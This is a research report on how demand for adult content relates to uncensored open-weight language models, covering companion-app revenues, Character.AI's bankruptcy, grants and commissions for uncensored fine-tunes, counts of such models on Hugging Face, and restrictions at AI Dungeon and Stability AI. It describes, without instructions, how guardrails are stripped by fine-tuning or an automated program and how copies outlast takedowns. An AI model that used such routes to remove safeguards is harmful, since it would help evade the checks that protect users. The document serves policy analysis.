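App-store estimates give a rough size for the market. Appfigures, which tracks app sales, counted 337 companion apps earning money in 2025, 128 of them released that year. Appetizer Mobile (2025) puts their combined revenue at $82 million for the first half of the year, with a forecast of just over $120 million for the whole year. The forecast looks low, since a second half equal to the first would bring the total to $164 million. These figures exclude ChatGPT and Grok and cover only mobile apps. Apple bars pornographic apps from its store,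 so the estimate probably misses many of the more explicit services, which operate as websites.

Companion apps are a small part of the AI market. Sensor Tower, another analytics company, expected in-app spending on all AI apps to pass $4 billion in the first half of 2026. Even if spending on companion apps had doubled in a year, it would have been only about 4 percent of that. But according to Digital Today, revenue from companion apps rose about 30 percent in the first quarter of 2026, faster than revenue from any other kind of generative AI app.

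Individual companies report larger sums. The character-chat app Chai increased its annual recurring revenue from $20 million to $48 million between January and October 2025, according to Chowdhry's *CHAI* (2025). Wrtn, a South Korean company, earns more than $8 million a month from storytelling apps for anime and game fans, according to Osawa's *An AI Storytelling Startup is On Pace to Generate $100 Million*. Sacra estimates that the companion app Replika earns $24 million to $30 million a year. EverAI, which owns Candy.ai, claims "nine-figure annualized revenue" in its guide for recruiters, *How to Pitch the Company to Candidates*. At the other extreme, TrustMRR, which checks start-ups' payment records, lists an explicit role-play site with 27 subscribers.

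| Service | Yearly revenue at the reported rate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Candy.ai and YumeAI (EverAI) | at least $100 million | Recruitment guide |
| Wrtn's storytelling apps | over $96 million | Company statement |
| Character.AI | about $64 million | Sworn court declaration |
| Chai | $48 million | Company announcement |
| Replika | $24–30 million | Sacra's estimate |
| OpenCharacter | about $3,400 | Payment records |

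None of these figures separates sexual role-play from the rest. EverAI's figure comes closest, because in its guide the company describes adult content as core to the business and tells recruiters to raise it with every candidate. But it is also the least reliable large figure in the table, since it comes from talking points meant to attract staff.

Explicit services can be cheap to run. Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information reported that most venture capital funds have agreements with their own investors that bar them from investing in pornography, but that many pornographic chatbots don't need venture capital. They charge for better models or faster replies and run on inexpensive models and basic websites. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) interviewed a developer in Paris who had built a companion site in three weeks.

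Some of these services exist because a large company released a model for free. One role-play site opened a paid chat service built on Meta's Llama 2 in July 2023, the month Meta released the model. Subscriptions started at $5 a month, and the founder told Fortune that annualized revenue had passed $1 million. The site's characters included sexualized children, so not all of that money came from clearly lawful use.

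The revenue a site generates can also go to other companies. Janitor AI has 2.5 million daily users, according to Forbes' *Three Dudes Run The Biggest AI Romantic Fantasy Site For Women* (2026). Many connect the site to a model they pay for elsewhere, for example through OpenRouter. Their spending then counts as revenue for OpenRouter and the company running the model, even though Janitor AI attracted the customers.

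The market may become harder to measure. In *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps*, Moore (2026) announced that Andreessen Horowitz would no longer rank products designed mainly for adult content, but told readers not to take this as a sign of falling demand.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI let people talk to invented characters but filtered out explicit sexual content. It filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026. According to its chief executive's sworn declaration, reported in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026), monthly subscription revenue grew from $0.6 million in January 2024 to $2.8 million in August 2026. Advertising, introduced in mid-2025, brought in another $2.5 million that August. Character.AI had about 12 million monthly users, who spent an average of two hours a day on the service, and it earned roughly 44 cents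 per user per month.

That did not cover the cost of running the models. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), drawing on 404 Media's account of the declaration, gives computing costs of $13.8 million a month in 2024 and $10 million in 2025. From January to August 2026 the company spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff. Monthly revenue peaked at $5.3 million, so eight months of revenue could not have exceeded

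8 × $5.3 million = $42.4 million

which is less than the computing bill alone. Investors had to cover much of the difference. They put in $150 million in 2023, in a round led by Andreessen Horowitz that valued the company at $1 billion, according to Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*.

Character.AI's revenue was rising when it failed, which is evidence against the idea that its filter ruined it by driving paying customers to explicit rivals. The company had also been sued by families of teenagers who died by suicide or harmed themselves, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, and from October 2025 it restricted open-ended chats for users under 18 and eventually ended them. Koebler reports that Character.AI considered its business unsustainable even without the legal costs. A service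 without the filter might have earned more per user, but it would have needed much higher prices or much cheaper models to break even.

Disney offered $20 million for a licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property. *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) records that on 4 November the court approved rules for competing bids. In early December, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) announced that a buyer had won the platform with a bid of over $32 million, subject to the court's approval, and that the service would stay open. The bid equals about six months of revenue at the August rate and 3 percent of the 2023 valuation. The lawsuits probably lowered the price, so it's a poor guide to the value of role-play services in general.

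Character.AI also tried to save money by retraining open-weight models instead of developing its own from scratch. Companies that released base models were therefore subsidizing a role-play service, which is the reverse of what the claim describes. A company that runs a retrained model on its own servers also has no need to publish it.

### Commissions

Venice.ai, which sells access to AI models, is the clearest example of a business paying for an uncensored model that anyone can download. In 2025 it commissioned Eric Hartford, who created the Dolphin family of uncensored models, to customize Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* found 73 republished copies of the custom version, about 30 times the average for an uncensored model. Venice did not have to pay the volunteers who made these copies.

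10a Labs also found 77 public code projects that used either this model or Venice's paid interface. They included coding assistants, security tools and at least one imitation of a chatbot marketed to criminals. This is a case of spillover, but the count doesn't separate projects that downloaded the model from those that depended on the paid interface, which Venice could cut off.

It is less clear that users seeking adult content paid for the commission. The commissioned model's page describes it as a general-purpose model for businesses that want control over their instructions and data. Venice evidently expects some customers to want adult content, since it sells a separate uncensored role-play model, at $0.50 per million input tokens compared with $0.20 for its general uncensored model, and offers image models for explicit pictures. But it also sells mainstream models such as GPT-5.4 and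 Claude Sonnet 4.6. 10a Labs does not give the price of the commission or Venice's revenue from role-play.

Dolphin existed before Venice commissioned a model from Hartford, who had by then been releasing uncensored models for about two years. In a May 2023 essay, he defended such models partly by calling erotic role-play a legitimate and legal use. He also mentioned novelists with evil characters and curiosity about dangerous subjects. Adult demand was therefore one of his stated reasons well before Venice paid him.

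### Hosting companies and prizes

A company that hosts community models charges people to use them. It often owes the person who fine-tuned the model nothing, because many open licences allow commercial use without payment. Some makers of role-play models choose licences that forbid commercial use, as the maker of Stheno, a popular fine-tune of Meta's Llama 3, did in 2024. Such a licence at least gives a hosting company a reason to ask permission and perhaps to offer something in return.

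Model makers sometimes receive computing time instead of money. A volunteer group called Anthracite makes the Magnum models, which imitate the prose of Anthropic's Claude 3 models. On a Magnum page from 2024, the group thanked the hosting company Featherless for sponsoring the computing used in training, but did not say how much it was worth. Featherless gets a new model to sell access to, and Anthracite does not have to pay for the computing. Magnum is popular for role-play, but on the page the group gives good prose as its aim and does not mention sexual content.

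In 2023 Chai, which runs a companion app, invited outside developers to submit language models, tested them on the app's users and advertised a $1 million prize fund for the best. This could have moved money directly from the app to hobbyists, but the advertisement doesn't establish how much Chai paid out. In it, Chai promoted the contest as a way to speed up AI research by the community and didn't mention adult use. Sacra now describes Chai's main model as proprietary.

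### Donations

Prominent volunteers often ask for donations through Patreon or Ko-fi. The quantizer TheBloke thanked patrons by name on model pages and offered donors priority help with questions and requests, along with access to a private chat room. Donors could therefore have influenced which models TheBloke converted. The pages did not list the total income or what donors used the models for.

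More recent volunteers have found support elsewhere. The busiest redistributor in 10a Labs' data, who accounts for 36 percent of all compressed copies, describes the work as a free-time project and thanks their own company for the use of its servers. Another enthusiast lends a powerful private computer. These contributions would not appear in Patreon's records and do not depend on role-play users having money to spare.

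Hugging Face also bears a large cost, because it stores public models and serves downloads without charging the people who upload them. If 10,000 people download a volunteer's 6.5 GB file, Hugging Face serves 65 terabytes of traffic. In August 2023, it raised $235 million from investors that included Google, Amazon and Nvidia. These companies sell computing services or chips, so they benefit when more people build with AI, regardless of what they build.

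### Grants and investment

On 30 August 2023, Andreessen Horowitz announced its first open-source AI grants in *Supporting the Open Source AI Community*. The firm said it wanted developers to continue their work without pressure to make a financial return, and it took no ownership stake in exchange. It did not publish the amounts. The eight recipients were:

- Eric Hartford, for uncensored models
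- Tom Jobbins, better known as TheBloke, for quantization
- Jon Durbin, for the Airoboros models
- Nous Research, for fine-tuned models such as Hermes
- Teknium, for methods of generating training data
- oobabooga, for an interface that runs models at home
- Woosuk Kwon and Zhuohan Li, for the model-serving program vLLM
- Jeremy Howard of fast.ai, for fine-tuning models for particular uses

This list covers nearly every step between a company releasing a model and a user running it on a laptop. It also overlaps with role-play, since the MythoMax merge drew on Hermes and Airoboros. But MythoMax came out before the grants were announced, so they cannot explain it. The grants mostly went to people who had already shown what they could do.

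Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm with interests across the AI industry, openly supported uncensored models but did not state adult use as a reason for any of its grants. Its money directly supported at least one such model, Dolphin 2.1, a widely used uncensored version of Mistral 7B. Hartford's page for the model credits the firm with sponsoring its training. Hartford's own interest in permitting erotica may have influenced what he made with the money.

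The firm has also backed businesses closer to adult demand, including Character.AI and Civitai, a site for sharing image models. It led a $5.1 million funding round in Civitai, which later lost its card payments over adult content. Investors like this can fund general platforms that many people use for adult content, even if they cannot invest in pornography itself.

General investors also funded other tools. Georgi Gerganov, who wrote llama.cpp, founded a company in 2023 with money from the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, who backed it as a way to run AI on ordinary devices.

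### The cost of the base models

All of these toolmakers start with a model that someone else has trained. The table compares the processor time for one uncensored fine-tune, Dolphin, with the time for several base models. Hartford's page for Dolphin reports 48 hours of training on four processors. The Llama 2 figures come from *Llama 2* (2023), by Touvron, Martin and colleagues at Meta, and the Llama 3.1 figure comes from Meta's published description of that model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* provides the remaining figure and values processor time at $2 an hour, the price used here for every model.

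| Training | Processor hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin 2.1, from Mistral 7B | 192 | $384 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 184,320 | $369,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.8 million | $5.6 million |
| Llama 2, all sizes | 3.3 million | $6.6 million |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 30.8 million | $62 million |

The processors differ in speed and price, so the comparisons are rough. The table also leaves out salaries, data and failed experiments, which can cost more than the final training run. Still, training a base model with 7 billion parameters took nearly a thousand times as much processor time as making an uncensored version of a model that size.

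Image models can be cheaper to train. In Sacra's *Dave Rogenmoser, CEO and co-founder of Jasper, on the generative AI opportunity*, the interviewer said Stability AI's chief executive had put the cost of training Stable Diffusion at less than $600,000.

Large companies pay for base models because they expect other benefits. In 2024, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave two reasons unrelated to erotica: Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, and it did not want to depend on a competitor's technology.

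This evidence suggests that people who want restricted uses pay mostly to run models and contribute something to the cheap final changes that hobbyists make to them. The traceable contributions to those changes are few: a commission at an undisclosed price, some computing time, a prize fund and donations from people whose purposes are unknown. Investors and large technology companies paid for the base models, much of the distribution and some of the best-known hobbyist work.

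The last layer nevertheless matters most for guardrails, since someone who wants a model that doesn't refuse has little use for the original release. But the processor time for a model like Dolphin 2.1 costs only about $384, so money from adult uses is unlikely to be decisive. Other users might not have supplied the labour of preparing training examples and trying hundreds of variations, and adult demand probably did more to motivate that work than to pay for it.

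Adult services could afford to do much more. At $100 million a year, EverAI would earn enough to cover DeepSeek-V3's final training run in about three weeks. NovelAI, a subscription fiction-writing service that permits adult content, trained a 13-billion-parameter model from scratch in 2023 but did not release its weights at the time. Role-play companies have little reason to fund a public base model while Meta, Alibaba and others give theirs away. If those releases stopped, some might train their own models but would probably keep them private.

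## Counts of uncensored models and of the software built on them

Payments to the people who modify open models are hard to trace, but the models are public, and so is much of the software that uses them. *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, from 10a Labs, gives the most detailed count of both. It found thousands of uncensored models. Sexual role-play and stories accounted for only a small part of the software built on them.

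### How 10a Labs counted

10a Labs searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and went through everything that 15 prolific producers had published. The search covered January 2024 to early March 2026 and turned up 17,727 repositories, pages that each hold a model or dataset with its files. GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, rejected 30 percent as false matches and sorted the remaining 12,360 into four groups:

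- 3,471 original uncensored models
- 8,164 compressed copies of uncensored models
- 547 merges
- 178 datasets that 10a Labs calls malicious

Together they equal well under one percent of the more than 3 million models on the site.

To count the software, 10a Labs searched GitHub, where programmers publish code. It narrowed 44,705 candidates to 1,643 projects that use, recommend or default to an uncensored model.

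Nobody checked GPT-5's sorting by hand, so its error rate is unknown. A keyword search also depends on how people describe their models, so it could miss a fine-tune for romantic stories whose page never mentions refusals. The count starts in January 2024, which leaves out MythoMax and the other role-play models of 2023. If adult demand mattered most at the beginning, as it did with videotape, the count would not show it.

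### Producers, growth and base models

At least 1,055 accounts produced original uncensored models. Of these, 61 percent published only one, while 22 accounts published 31 percent of the total. One of the most active accounts worked through 72 families of base models in 79 days, which looks more like someone running a program on every new release than someone refining a model for role-play.

Output jumped after November 2025, when a program that automates guardrail removal appeared. Producers had published about 89 originals a month over the previous 22 months. Over the next four and a half months they published about 338 a month, and the number of producers rose from roughly 640 to 1,055. About half of the people who used the program published more than one model, compared with 25 to 31 percent of those who relied on fine-tuning.

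The program does not account for all of the growth. It produced 54 percent of new originals in early 2026. If that share held for the whole period, then the monthly output was

338 × 0.54 ≈ 183 models made with the program

338 − 183 ≈ 155 models made without it

and the second figure is still about 74 percent above the earlier average. Output may already have been rising before the program appeared, which a 22-month average would hide.

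The program's developer is the hobbyist who proposed the XTC sampler and tested it mostly in role-play chats. This is the closest link so far between role-play and the removal of guardrails. But the developer gave a political reason for the work in a National Public Radio story that WYSU republished, objecting that a few big companies decide what is acceptable and create a "stifling intellectual climate". *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that academic researchers had published the finding behind the method in 2024. Other people were already applying the method by hand, so someone else would probably have automated it before long.

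The choice of base models depends on what is available. Chinese models were the base for 1 percent of new uncensored repositories in early 2024 and 55 percent in the second quarter of 2025. Their share has since stayed between 43 and 51 percent. Alibaba's Qwen family accounts for 80 percent of the repositories with a Chinese base, and Meta's Llama for about half of those with an identified Western base. The most prolific producer mostly modifies Chinese models, but two other leading producers mostly modify Western ones, so 10a Labs doubts that producers prefer Chinese models as such. Chinese models have become popular generally, making up 41 percent of all Hugging Face downloads in the year to March 2026.

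Qwen is far more common than DeepSeek among uncensored models, even though people on OpenRouter used Qwen mainly for programming and DeepSeek mainly for role-play and chat. Size is a simpler explanation for this than the possibility that role-play doesn't drive production. Qwen comes in small versions that fit on a laptop, and 41 percent of the entries in the count have between 3 and 8 billion parameters. DeepSeek's best-known models are far too large to fit on a laptop.

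### Why copies outlast the original

When a volunteer compresses someone else's model and uploads the result to Hugging Face, the site stores it as separate files under the volunteer's account. Those files remain if the original page is deleted. Other people may also have put the model in Ollama's registry or kept it on their own computers. Removing the model completely would therefore require deleting every copy, and nobody has a complete list of them.

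The 3,471 originals had 8,164 copies, or about 2.4 each, but the copies were unevenly distributed. Other accounts made roughly 1,800 copies of the most prolific producer's 192 originals, more than nine each. The remaining originals averaged about 1.9 copies, and many probably have none. One volunteer may also post the same model in several formats, all of which would disappear if that account were closed, so an original with two copies does not necessarily have two independent backups.

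Copies on other sites offer better protection. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) searched five other platforms for the uncensored models they had identified on Hugging Face and found that 33 percent had spread there.

The three largest accounts made 52 percent of the copies. The last column below gives 10a Labs' figure for the percentage of each account's output that was uncensored.

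| Account | Copies | Share of all copies | Uncensored share of its output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team that takes public requests | 2,905 | 36% | 80% |
| Account that chose models by uncensoring keywords | 936 | 11% | 74% |
| Student who converts models of all kinds | 364 | 4% | 6% |
| Community that converts models for Apple computers | 218 | 3% | 45% |
| Three-person conversion service | 127 | 2% | Low |

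The percentages in the last column are doubtful. The student has published more than 26,000 models, and 364 is about 1.4 percent of that, not 6 percent. If the Apple community's percentage were right, it would have published only about 484 models in total, which seems very few for a group of some 4,000 members. 10a Labs may have divided by the number of models its own searches found, which would overstate the share of these accounts' models that are uncensored.

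### Few of the applications are sexual

General-purpose chatbots make up 37 percent of the 1,643 GitHub projects. Security tools and programs that process documents make up 16 percent each. Only 92 projects, or 5.6 percent, are for sexual role-play (76) or sexual stories (16). They are also unpopular, with an average of 3.7 stars each and about 3 percent of the roughly 11,600 stars that GitHub users gave all the projects.

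There are 257 security tools, nearly three times the number of sexual projects. If the software reflects demand, security work, both lawful and criminal, creates more demand for uncensored models than erotica does.

According to 10a Labs, the sexual projects use models repackaged by others and contribute no original ones. This directly challenges the claim, which depends on people with restricted uses building things that others can use.

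The timing of the growth also suggests causes other than erotica. Programmers created about 30 projects a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began in mid-2025, months before the automated program appeared, and 10a Labs connects it to Ollama's growing maturity. Ollama appears in the instructions of 43 percent of the projects, while 14 percent mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. Thirty percent of the projects use the Dolphin family of uncensored models, largely because Ollama users can install it with a single command. Ease of installation seems to have influenced programmers more than the supply of new uncensored models.

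The 25 percent of projects that 10a Labs classed as explicitly malicious include more than those that help with hacking. The category also covers projects whose content specifically exploits the absence of guardrails, and some lawful explicit fiction could fit that description.

### What the 5.6 percent could miss

A defender of the claim could reply that descriptions of general chatbots can leave out sexual use, since a program described only as an uncensored chatbot will write erotica as readily as it answers questions about chemistry. Similarly, AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) examined free browser demonstrations of general image tools on Hugging Face and found that requests for non-consensual intimate images appeared to be common. But people may use a free public image tool quite differently from a text program they have to install.

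This reply can raise the figure only so far. General chatbots make up about 608 of the projects. If a quarter of them were mainly for sexual use, the total would be

(152 + 92) ÷ 1,643 ≈ 15 percent

and if all of them were, it would be 43 percent. Even on that extreme assumption, most of the projects would have some other purpose. These are shares of projects, however, and a single popular chatbot could have more users than all the others together.

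The defender's stronger reply is that most private use leaves no public code. Someone who opens a downloaded model in LM Studio or SillyTavern has no reason to publish anything on GitHub, and a company that runs a paid role-play site has good reason to keep its code private. Programmers who build security tools, by contrast, often publish them so that colleagues can use them or employers can see them.

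Lin and colleagues counted both published code and finished websites. Of 229 GitHub projects that used uncensored models, 14 (6.1 percent) were for sexual role-play or stories, which is close to the 10a Labs figure. But of 52 websites that ran on such models, 37 (71 percent) offered sexual role-play. The website figure is too high to represent the whole market, because two of the seven directories that supplied the sample listed only sexual applications. Even so, the contrast shows that GitHub is a poor place to look for commercial role-play.

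Evidence from websites also weakens the claim that sexual projects add no original models. Lin and colleagues found a service for sexual role-play and stories that had developed its own uncensored models and released them on Hugging Face. In the 10a Labs sample, the sexual project with the most stars uses a model that someone, possibly not the project's author, fine-tuned specifically for explicit content.

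Producers' stated purposes give a better idea of why they make their models. Lin and colleagues searched model descriptions and found sexual role-play in 3,446 of 11,598 models (30 percent) and offensive cybersecurity in 413 (3.6 percent). Their search terms, which included "NSFW" and "lewd", favoured sexual models. About three-quarters of the models were also compressed copies, so a single popular role-play model could be counted many times. Still, these problems alone can't easily explain a ratio of eight role-play models to one cybersecurity model.

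Role-play communities also supply a small part of the training material. Lin and colleagues identified 398 datasets with harmful content, 28 of which consisted of text that people had collected from sites such as Reddit, role-play forums and character-chat services.

A more basic problem with using the 5.6 percent as evidence against the claim is that it measures what programmers do with the models, while the claim is about why the models exist. If adult demand leads people to build tools that also benefit others, most of the software built on those tools should be non-sexual. Dolphin's creator, for example, gave erotic role-play as one reason for making uncensored models, and programmers now use the Dolphin family in 499 projects, most of which have nothing to do with erotica.

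Demand for restricted uses may also influence which models get copied. 10a Labs reports that user requests drive some of the copying, and the busiest redistributor runs a public request system with about 3,000 discussions. If role-play users make most of the requests, they help decide which models become easy to run at home, even if none of them writes software. But they might make very few, since 10a Labs does not break the requests down by purpose.

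Those requests are probably the best place to start settling the dispute, because they are public and dated. A researcher could sort a random sample by type of model and by the other models the same person had asked for, then sort the originals similarly, using their training data and their producers' early messages. The claim would be much stronger if most of the heavily copied originals began as role-play models, and much weaker if most were general assistants that producers modified within days of release with no particular use in mind.

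Neither method measures private use. To measure it, researchers would need records from people who run models at home and agree to share what kind of task each conversation involved. OpenRouter's records can't substitute for these, because only one of the 529 models available there in October 2025 was uncensored, according to Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025).

### Why the totals differ

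Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models altered by one popular method in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WYSU. Stokel-Walker reports that in July it listed more than 6,500 models with at least one of three labels indicating missing guardrails. The May and July figures are well above the 3,471 originals that 10a Labs counted, but well below its total of 12,360 repositories.

| Source | Latest data | What it counts | Total |
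|---|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Originals only | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Originals, copies, merges and datasets | 12,360 |
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Uncensored models, including copies | 11,598 |
| *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | 2025 | Repositories that match a list of keywords | 8,608 |
| WYSU | May 2026 | Models altered by one method | over 6,000 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models with any of three labels | over 6,500 |

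The counts differ mainly because some include copies. A count of everything on the site with a certain label includes every repackaged version, while the figure of 3,471 excludes them. Counting by label also misses anything published without the expected word.

Researchers also disagree about what makes a model uncensored. Lin and colleagues include base models that never had guardrails. Sokhansanj's keywords include "roleplay", which can bring in role-play models that still refuse some requests. The 10a Labs originals and copies add up to 11,635, which is almost the same as the total from Lin and colleagues, but this is a coincidence, since the two counts cover different periods and use different definitions.

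Measured growth also depends on the definition. WYSU reports a tenfold rise, but only for a single method, and some producers probably switched to it from fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues counted 872 new uncensored models in March 2025, including copies. 10a Labs gives a peak of 879 to 1,077 a month in early 2026. Those two figures suggest modest growth in a year when the monthly number of originals multiplied. The safest conclusion is that production of originals rose sharply after November 2025. It is less certain how much the total supply grew.

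### What downloads measure

According to Hugging Face, about half of the models on its site have fewer than 200 downloads, while the 200 most popular account for 49.6 percent of all downloads. Downloads of uncensored models are similarly concentrated. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* reports that the top 5 percent of publishers account for over 60 percent of downloads in its sample. The number of models can therefore rise quickly while the number that people use hardly changes.

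The number of downloads also differs from the number of users. Hugging Face's internal data counts at most one download per user, per model, per day, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence*. Someone who tries an original model and three compressed copies in an afternoon adds four downloads, while a company that downloads a model once and uses it to serve a million role-play customers adds one. *The ATOM Report* (2026) notes that downloads can undercount use in this way, and can overcount it when automated software tests repeatedly fetch the same small models. It still finds that downloads correlate strongly with the other available evidence of use.

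*Economies of Open Intelligence* counts only downloads from a model's first year, to reduce the effect of automated downloads. This works for comparing current models but would hide continued use of an older model that is popular for role-play.

The models that Lin and colleagues collected had an average of 15,461 downloads each, but this average can be misleading because ten models accounted for nearly half of the total. Most of the ten were official releases from companies and research groups, not models that hobbyists had altered. Download figures also don't show what a model is used for, so a novelist, a security tester and a fraudster who download the same file are counted alike.

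### Removing models and accounts

10a Labs calls the redistributors the ecosystem's narrowest point because a few accounts affect so much of the supply. If Hugging Face closed the three largest redistributor accounts, 4,205 compressed copies would disappear. But 3,959 would remain, along with the original models, which anyone with modest skills could compress again.

After 10a Labs collected its data, the second-largest redistributor's profile disappeared from Hugging Face, along with all 936 of its copies. 10a Labs says the models persist as copies elsewhere, but it does not say how many of the 936 users can still find in compressed form. That figure would show how much protection the other copies provide against such a loss. It would also help to know whether other volunteers replaced the missing files, and how quickly.

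The British piracy cases suggest that the scale of a takedown matters. Users easily got around the blocking of one site, but blocking many at once changed their behaviour for a while. Closing a single redistributor is like blocking one site, while closing several on the same day would probably inconvenience casual users more, especially if Ollama also removed its copies. A determined user could still compress an original, or remove the guardrails from an ordinary model with the automated program. The program's developer is working to keep it available if hosting sites begin removing such models, according to the National Public Radio story on WYSU.

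Takedowns still have some use. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that criminals being able to remove safeguards themselves is different from offering the results to everyone. Hosting sites can influence how much effort a casual user has to make, but they have much less influence over a skilled one.

Publishers can also hide what they upload. After Civitai, a site for sharing image models, removed models that imitated real people, users reposted them on Hugging Face under names such as "Test model", according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. A separate website identified each one. If publishers of uncensored language models did the same, keyword searches would find fewer of those models, and later counts might show a decline that had not happened.

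Broad action would affect many lawful users. Closing the student's account would remove more than 25,000 models unrelated to uncensoring. *Economies of Open Intelligence* reports that three organizations, including the community that converts models for Apple computers, together account for over 22 percent of recent downloads. Even a redistributor who handles only uncensored models serves people who write explicit fiction or test their own company's security. A researcher quoted in the same WYSU article says police may also use such models to simulate possible terrorist attacks.

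Hugging Face's current policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code, but weakening a model's refusals does not by itself show such a purpose. In early October 2026 it removed a model whose publisher had advertised it for offensive cyberattacks. Stokel-Walker found that a similar model from the same publisher was still available in November, though users had to accept conditions before downloading it. He also found other publishers openly advertising models for attacks. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed only one. Nvidia agreed in September to buy the company for $12.9 billion, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026) that the site would stay open to models "from every model builder".

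Removing models that publishers advertise for crime would affect few people who want erotica, because those models are labelled for a different use. But most uncensored models would stay online, including the general ones that role-play users download, and someone planning an attack could download those too.

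## What happened when services banned or allowed adult content

When a service bans sexual content on a known date, researchers can look at the following weeks to see whether its users stop, switch to another company or start running models themselves. Restrictions at four companies between 2021 and 2025 led to protests, and at least two caused users or their files to move elsewhere. There is much less evidence about what happens when a large service starts allowing such content, because OpenAI never released the adult mode it announced.

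### AI Dungeon and its rivals

AI Dungeon is a text game in which a language model continues whatever story the player begins. The Utah company Latitude launched it in December 2019 with a model OpenAI had released openly, and in July 2020 added GPT-3, OpenAI's more powerful closed model. Sexual stories were popular. Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) describes an analysis by a player who had found a security flaw that exposed every story. Of 188,000 adventures from four days in April 2021, 31 percent contained words suggesting explicit sex.

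That month OpenAI discovered that some players were generating sexual stories about children, and it demanded immediate action. According to AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, Latitude had to either build its own filter at very short notice or adopt OpenAI's, which would also have blocked ordinary sex scenes and fantasy violence. Latitude built its own and launched it on 26 April without warning players. The filter made many mistakes, and even a mention of an "8-year-old laptop" could trigger it. Latitude's staff also read private stories that the filter flagged. The rules still allowed sexual stories about adults.

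Utah Business reported three weeks later that the game's Google Play rating, once as high as 4.8, had dropped to 2.6. Its reporter had watched the Discord server of a new rival, NovelAI, grow from no members to more than 6,000 in a few days. NovelAI used GPT-Neo, an open-weight model from EleutherAI. CoreWeave, which supplied NovelAI's computing power, later said NovelAI had 40,000 registered users and more than 10,000 subscribers. CoreWeave dates NovelAI's launch to late April, but NovelAI's *Celebrating 3 Years of Imagined Worlds* (2024) gives 16 June, so its exact rate of growth is unclear.

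Some players began running models on their own computers. KoboldAI (2021), the story-writing program, existed by 2 May, six days after the filter appeared, though its developer may have started earlier. By 17 May its instructions explained how to download saved adventures from AI Dungeon and import them, so the developer very likely expected AI Dungeon players to arrive. Running GPT-Neo at home required a graphics card with 8 GB of memory, but people without one could run it on Google's servers.

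This is the best evidence that a restriction helped create a tool for open models. It is weaker evidence about bans on erotica, because Latitude still allowed erotica about adults. Many players objected to the false alarms and to strangers reading their stories, and the security flaw gave them another reason to worry about privacy. The timing also helped the rivals, because EleutherAI had released GPT-Neo only in March. A few months earlier, players who wanted to leave would have had much less to move to.

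Nobody published a count of the players who left AI Dungeon. According to OpenAI's website, the game had more than 20,000 players a day. Latitude had attracted over a million players within weeks of the launch. NovelAI had 6,000 Discord members, equal to 30 percent of 20,000, and 40,000 registered users, equal to 4 percent of a million. Some of NovelAI's users had probably never played AI Dungeon.

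A supplier's restrictions can drive away a business as well as its customers. Latitude, too, moved away from OpenAI. It stopped reading players' stories in August 2021. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* quotes Latitude's announcement that month that it would send requests blocked by OpenAI's filter to its own models instead. Latitude later changed its main supplier.

### Stable Diffusion 2.0

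Users of open-weight models can respond to a new restriction by continuing to use the old version. In November 2022 Stability AI released version 2.0 of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, after filtering sexual images out of the training data. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, wanted to stop people from making sexual images of children. According to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*, he argued that an open model could safely include pictures of children or sexual pictures, but not both. He told critics that they could use fine-tuning to restore sexual content. A group called Unstable Diffusion planned to crowdfund models without restrictions.

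Many people stayed with the first version. In December 2023, a Stanford report still called an older version "the most popular model for generating explicit imagery", according to Fortune (2023). *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found that Stable Diffusion 1.5 had more than 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face, nearly three times as many as a leading version of Flux, a newer rival. That figure includes downloads for every purpose, so it does not measure sexual use.

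*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared the modified models that users had posted on Civitai. The last column below is calculated from the previous two.

| Version | Sexual images in training data | Sexual models on Civitai | Sexual models per non-sexual model | Non-sexual models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x (August 2022) | Included | 37,075 | 0.49 | about 75,700 |
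| 2.x (November 2022) | Filtered out | 186 | 0.20 | about 930 |
| SDXL (July 2023) | Not disclosed | 19,015 | 0.69 | about 27,600 |

Version 2.x had about 200 times fewer sexual models than version 1.x, but it also had about 80 times fewer non-sexual ones, so most of the gap reflects version 2.x's general unpopularity.

That unpopularity has two plausible explanations. One is that sexual content attracted so many hobbyists to a base model that others followed to get the best tools and the most choice. Adult demand would then have helped decide which model became the standard for everyone. The other is that Stability AI had also replaced the component that interprets prompts, which made it harder to imitate particular artists and celebrities. Kamachee and colleagues quote a Reddit user who called version 2.0 poor for celebrities, artists and sexual content.

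People again built both kinds of model on SDXL. Kamachee and colleagues infer that Stability AI had gone back to training on sexual images, although the SDXL technical report does not mention this. SDXL was also a larger and better model, so its success does not show which explanation is right.

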